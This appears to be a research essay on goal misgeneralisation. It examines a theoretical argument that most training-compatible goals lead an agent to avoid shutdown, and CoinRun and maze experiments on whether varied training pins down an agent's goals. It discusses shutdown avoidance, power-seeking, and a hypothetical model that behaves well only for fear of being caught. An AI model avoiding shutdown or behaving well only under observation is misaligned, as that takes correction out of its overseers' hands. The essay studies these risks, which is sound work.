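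Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this behaviour, including the one in CoinRun. Goal misgeneralisation means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term when an agent could do the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour fits a different task, whether or not the agent represents a goal internally.

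### Swapping the reward for shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a new state, where one action is certain to lead to a shutdown state that the agent has also never visited. Some of the states that other actions lead to are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can collect a recurrent state's reward many times.

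A recurrent state qualifies for the argument if the agent's expected discounted number of visits to it is greater than 1. If the agent can reach the state in k steps and then stay there, that number is

γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ).

Such a state qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away when γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

Suppose shutdown is strictly the best choice under some goal compatible with training. The shutdown state must then have a higher reward than any qualifying recurrent state, or the agent would do better to visit the recurrent state repeatedly. If we swap the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these recurrent states, the agent can collect the higher reward more than once, so shutdown is no longer best. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal should still be compatible.

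With n qualifying states, there are n such swaps. Each produces a different goal, since the location of the highest reward among these states shows which swap took place. Therefore at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit avoid shutdown, counting ties as avoiding it. With n = 9, the bound is 90%.

The argument depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
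- That goal is a uniformly random draw from the compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The swap also requires the agent's training behaviour to remain optimal, a condition that isn't on this list. If the agent could have reached an unvisited state during training by acting differently, a very large reward there may make that behaviour suboptimal. For example, a robot that always turned right in training can't have had a goal that made turning left much better. This problem doesn't arise in CoinRun, because the agent can't get from a level with the coin at the end to a level with the coin elsewhere.

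The assumption about negative rewards matters greatly. Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent can move in one step to any of nine states and stay there, and it receives the shutdown reward only once. If all ten rewards, including the one for shutdown, are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is more than ten times the largest of the others, which happens about once in ten billion draws. If the rewards are between −1 and 0, shutdown is best in 65% of draws because it ends the negative rewards. If the agent received the shutdown reward at every later step too, as in the 2021 theorems, shutdown would be best in exactly 10% of draws for either range. The result therefore depends as much on how the model treats the end of an episode as on how many options the agent has.

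### Are compatible goals equally likely?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls the assumption of a uniform draw "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward". Turner had objected to the assumption in an online discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's paper. His example was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. In a maze with the cheese elsewhere, a goal compatible with its training could reward almost anything, such as standing in the bottom-left square. Very few of these goals would send the mouse to the top right or make it search for cheese, but the trained mouse tended to do both. Turner had predicted this because he thought training strengthens motives related to whatever accompanied reward.

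Krakovna agreed that the assumption is strong and that the compatible set doesn't predict behaviour in general, but claimed that it can still predict a tendency to avoid shutdown. She also suggested that the motives Turner described were a kind of compatible goal, and expected them to lead to some power-seeking because power-seeking often accompanies reward. She added that the paper was about standard reinforcement learning, not language models. Another participant pointed out that the network doesn't need to contain a reward function, as long as its behaviour is optimal for one.

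Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but he didn't think the assumptions were realistic. He still expected agents that pursue goals to seek useful means, though he didn't consider this theorem a good reason to expect it.

Krakovna's suggestion about motives is plausible, but it relies on what accompanied reward in training rather than on a count of goals, and what accompanies reward depends on the tasks. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the episode, so the agent received reward only when an episode ended. A motive to end episodes quickly would fit that training and would favour shutdown.

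Langosco and colleagues' experiments also show why it can be hard to say which goal an agent has learned. Their agents had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 cases, away from the position with the highest estimate. The policy's behaviour therefore fitted a goal of moving right, although the critic's estimates fitted a goal of reaching the wall.

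### Why variety should now weaken the conclusion

Under Krakovna and Kramar's definition of the compatible set, every state that the agent visits in training adds a condition that compatible goals must meet. If wider training leaves the agent's behaviour in the old states unchanged, it can therefore remove goals from the set but can't add any. This is an inference from their definition, and they don't discuss it themselves.

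Training on extra tasks also leaves fewer states whose rewards can be swapped freely. Suppose there are nine qualifying recurrent states, and the extra tasks take the agent through six of them. The theorem as stated no longer applies, because the agent can now reach training states from the new state. The swap still works for the other three, provided the agent can't reach them or the shutdown state from the states it has visited. The guaranteed share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown then falls from 90% to 75%. If training includes the shutdown choice itself, every compatible goal favours whatever the trained agent does there, so there is no need to count goals.

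On this route, variety therefore weakens the argument for power-seeking. When an agent learns its task late, variety strengthens the argument, because options are worth more if the best outcome differs between tasks. Both effects can occur in one agent. Suppose a robot trains on deliveries to fifty rooms and learns the room number only after it enters the hall. It has more reason to put effort into gaining access to many doors than a robot trained to deliver to only one room. But it has also visited fifty rooms, so its training determines more of what it will do in the building.

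The inference fails if new tasks let the agent reach new states. Suppose the extra deliveries are on another floor, so the robot gets access to a lift. Training covers some rooms on that floor, but from a new state the robot might now be able to reach 99 unfamiliar recurrent states instead of nine. The bound then rises from 90% to 99%, even though the robot has visited more states.

An agent can also reach unfamiliar states by becoming more competent. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which regrew more slowly when few were left, and the researchers never reset the environment. At first the agent chopped so badly that any improvement brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

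When new training tasks shrink the set of compatible goals, the share that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown can rise or fall. Suppose 90 of 100 compatible goals would lead it to avoid shutdown, and new tasks rule out 50 of the 100. The share falls to 80% if all 50 come from those 90, and rises to 100% if the 50 include the other ten. The bound falls because less of the set can be swapped, but the true share depends on which goals the tasks rule out.

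New training tasks may also fail to separate the goals that matter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers agents trained on feedback from an evaluator that could make mistakes. Even if the evaluator is always right during training, the agent may learn to predict its verdicts rather than to be honest. Training on a thousand more subjects wouldn't distinguish these goals if the evaluator were right about all of them. Similarly, Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that behaves well only because it knows bad behaviour could lead to its shutdown. Tasks in which it still expects to be caught misbehaving wouldn't distinguish it from a model with the intended goal.

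### Experiments that moved the coin

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments directly tested whether variety narrows down what an agent pursues. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agents had trained on many different layouts, but they still ignored the coin when the researchers moved it from its usual place. The researchers then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

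Agents can touch the coin by accident on their way to the end, so the researchers measured the failure by comparing their results with a baseline policy that couldn't see the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed at random. That was only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline, and the agent may have gained those points by avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

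Varying the goal's position slightly in every training level can do less to teach an agent the intended goal than varying it widely in a few levels. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was placed randomly within a region in the top-right corner. As the region grew, the mouse performed better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. In every training maze, going to the corner had still brought it close to the cheese.

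Relevant variety helped in most later experiments, but the amount needed varied. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the CoinRun experiments didn't test any non-zero share below 2%. Two of their own three environments needed a share several times as large. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a world where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

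These results support the prediction that variety narrows down an agent's goals, but they also count against the uniform draw. The CoinRun agents had never visited the states in newly generated test levels, so under a uniform draw, moving the coin in other levels would have given no information about what they would pursue there. But moving the coin in a small share of levels changed their behaviour in new levels generally. Networks generalise from the cases they have seen, so the right kind of variety can rule out goals across many states at once, including states the agent has never visited. None of these experiments gave an agent a choice about shutdown, so they don't show that an agent with a better-determined goal is more likely to accept shutdown.

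In the experiment with keys and boxes, also by Langosco and colleagues, the agent's habit of collecting keys was so strong that it sometimes tried to reach the ones shown in its inventory display. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a milder effect in language-model agents. They reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked their way, but a key also influenced their behaviour when there was no door. The paper conjectures that the agents had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the habit came from earlier training, and knowing how varied the tasks were in a later stage of reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough to tell which goals the agent already had when that stage began.

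*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments on agents trained in successive stages. It compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tests whether knowing the pipeline is enough to predict what the agents will pursue. This kind of evidence could replace the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely.

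Developers also need to know which features to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible return is within a small margin of the lowest achievable, its return will be within that margin of the best possible on any mixture of the levels available in training. This guarantee assumes that the training program can produce levels that separate the intended goal from the alternatives, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. More users, cities and restaurants would have added variety to its training, but developers could not have told from those bookings whether it had learned to arrange the meetings people wanted or just to book restaurants.
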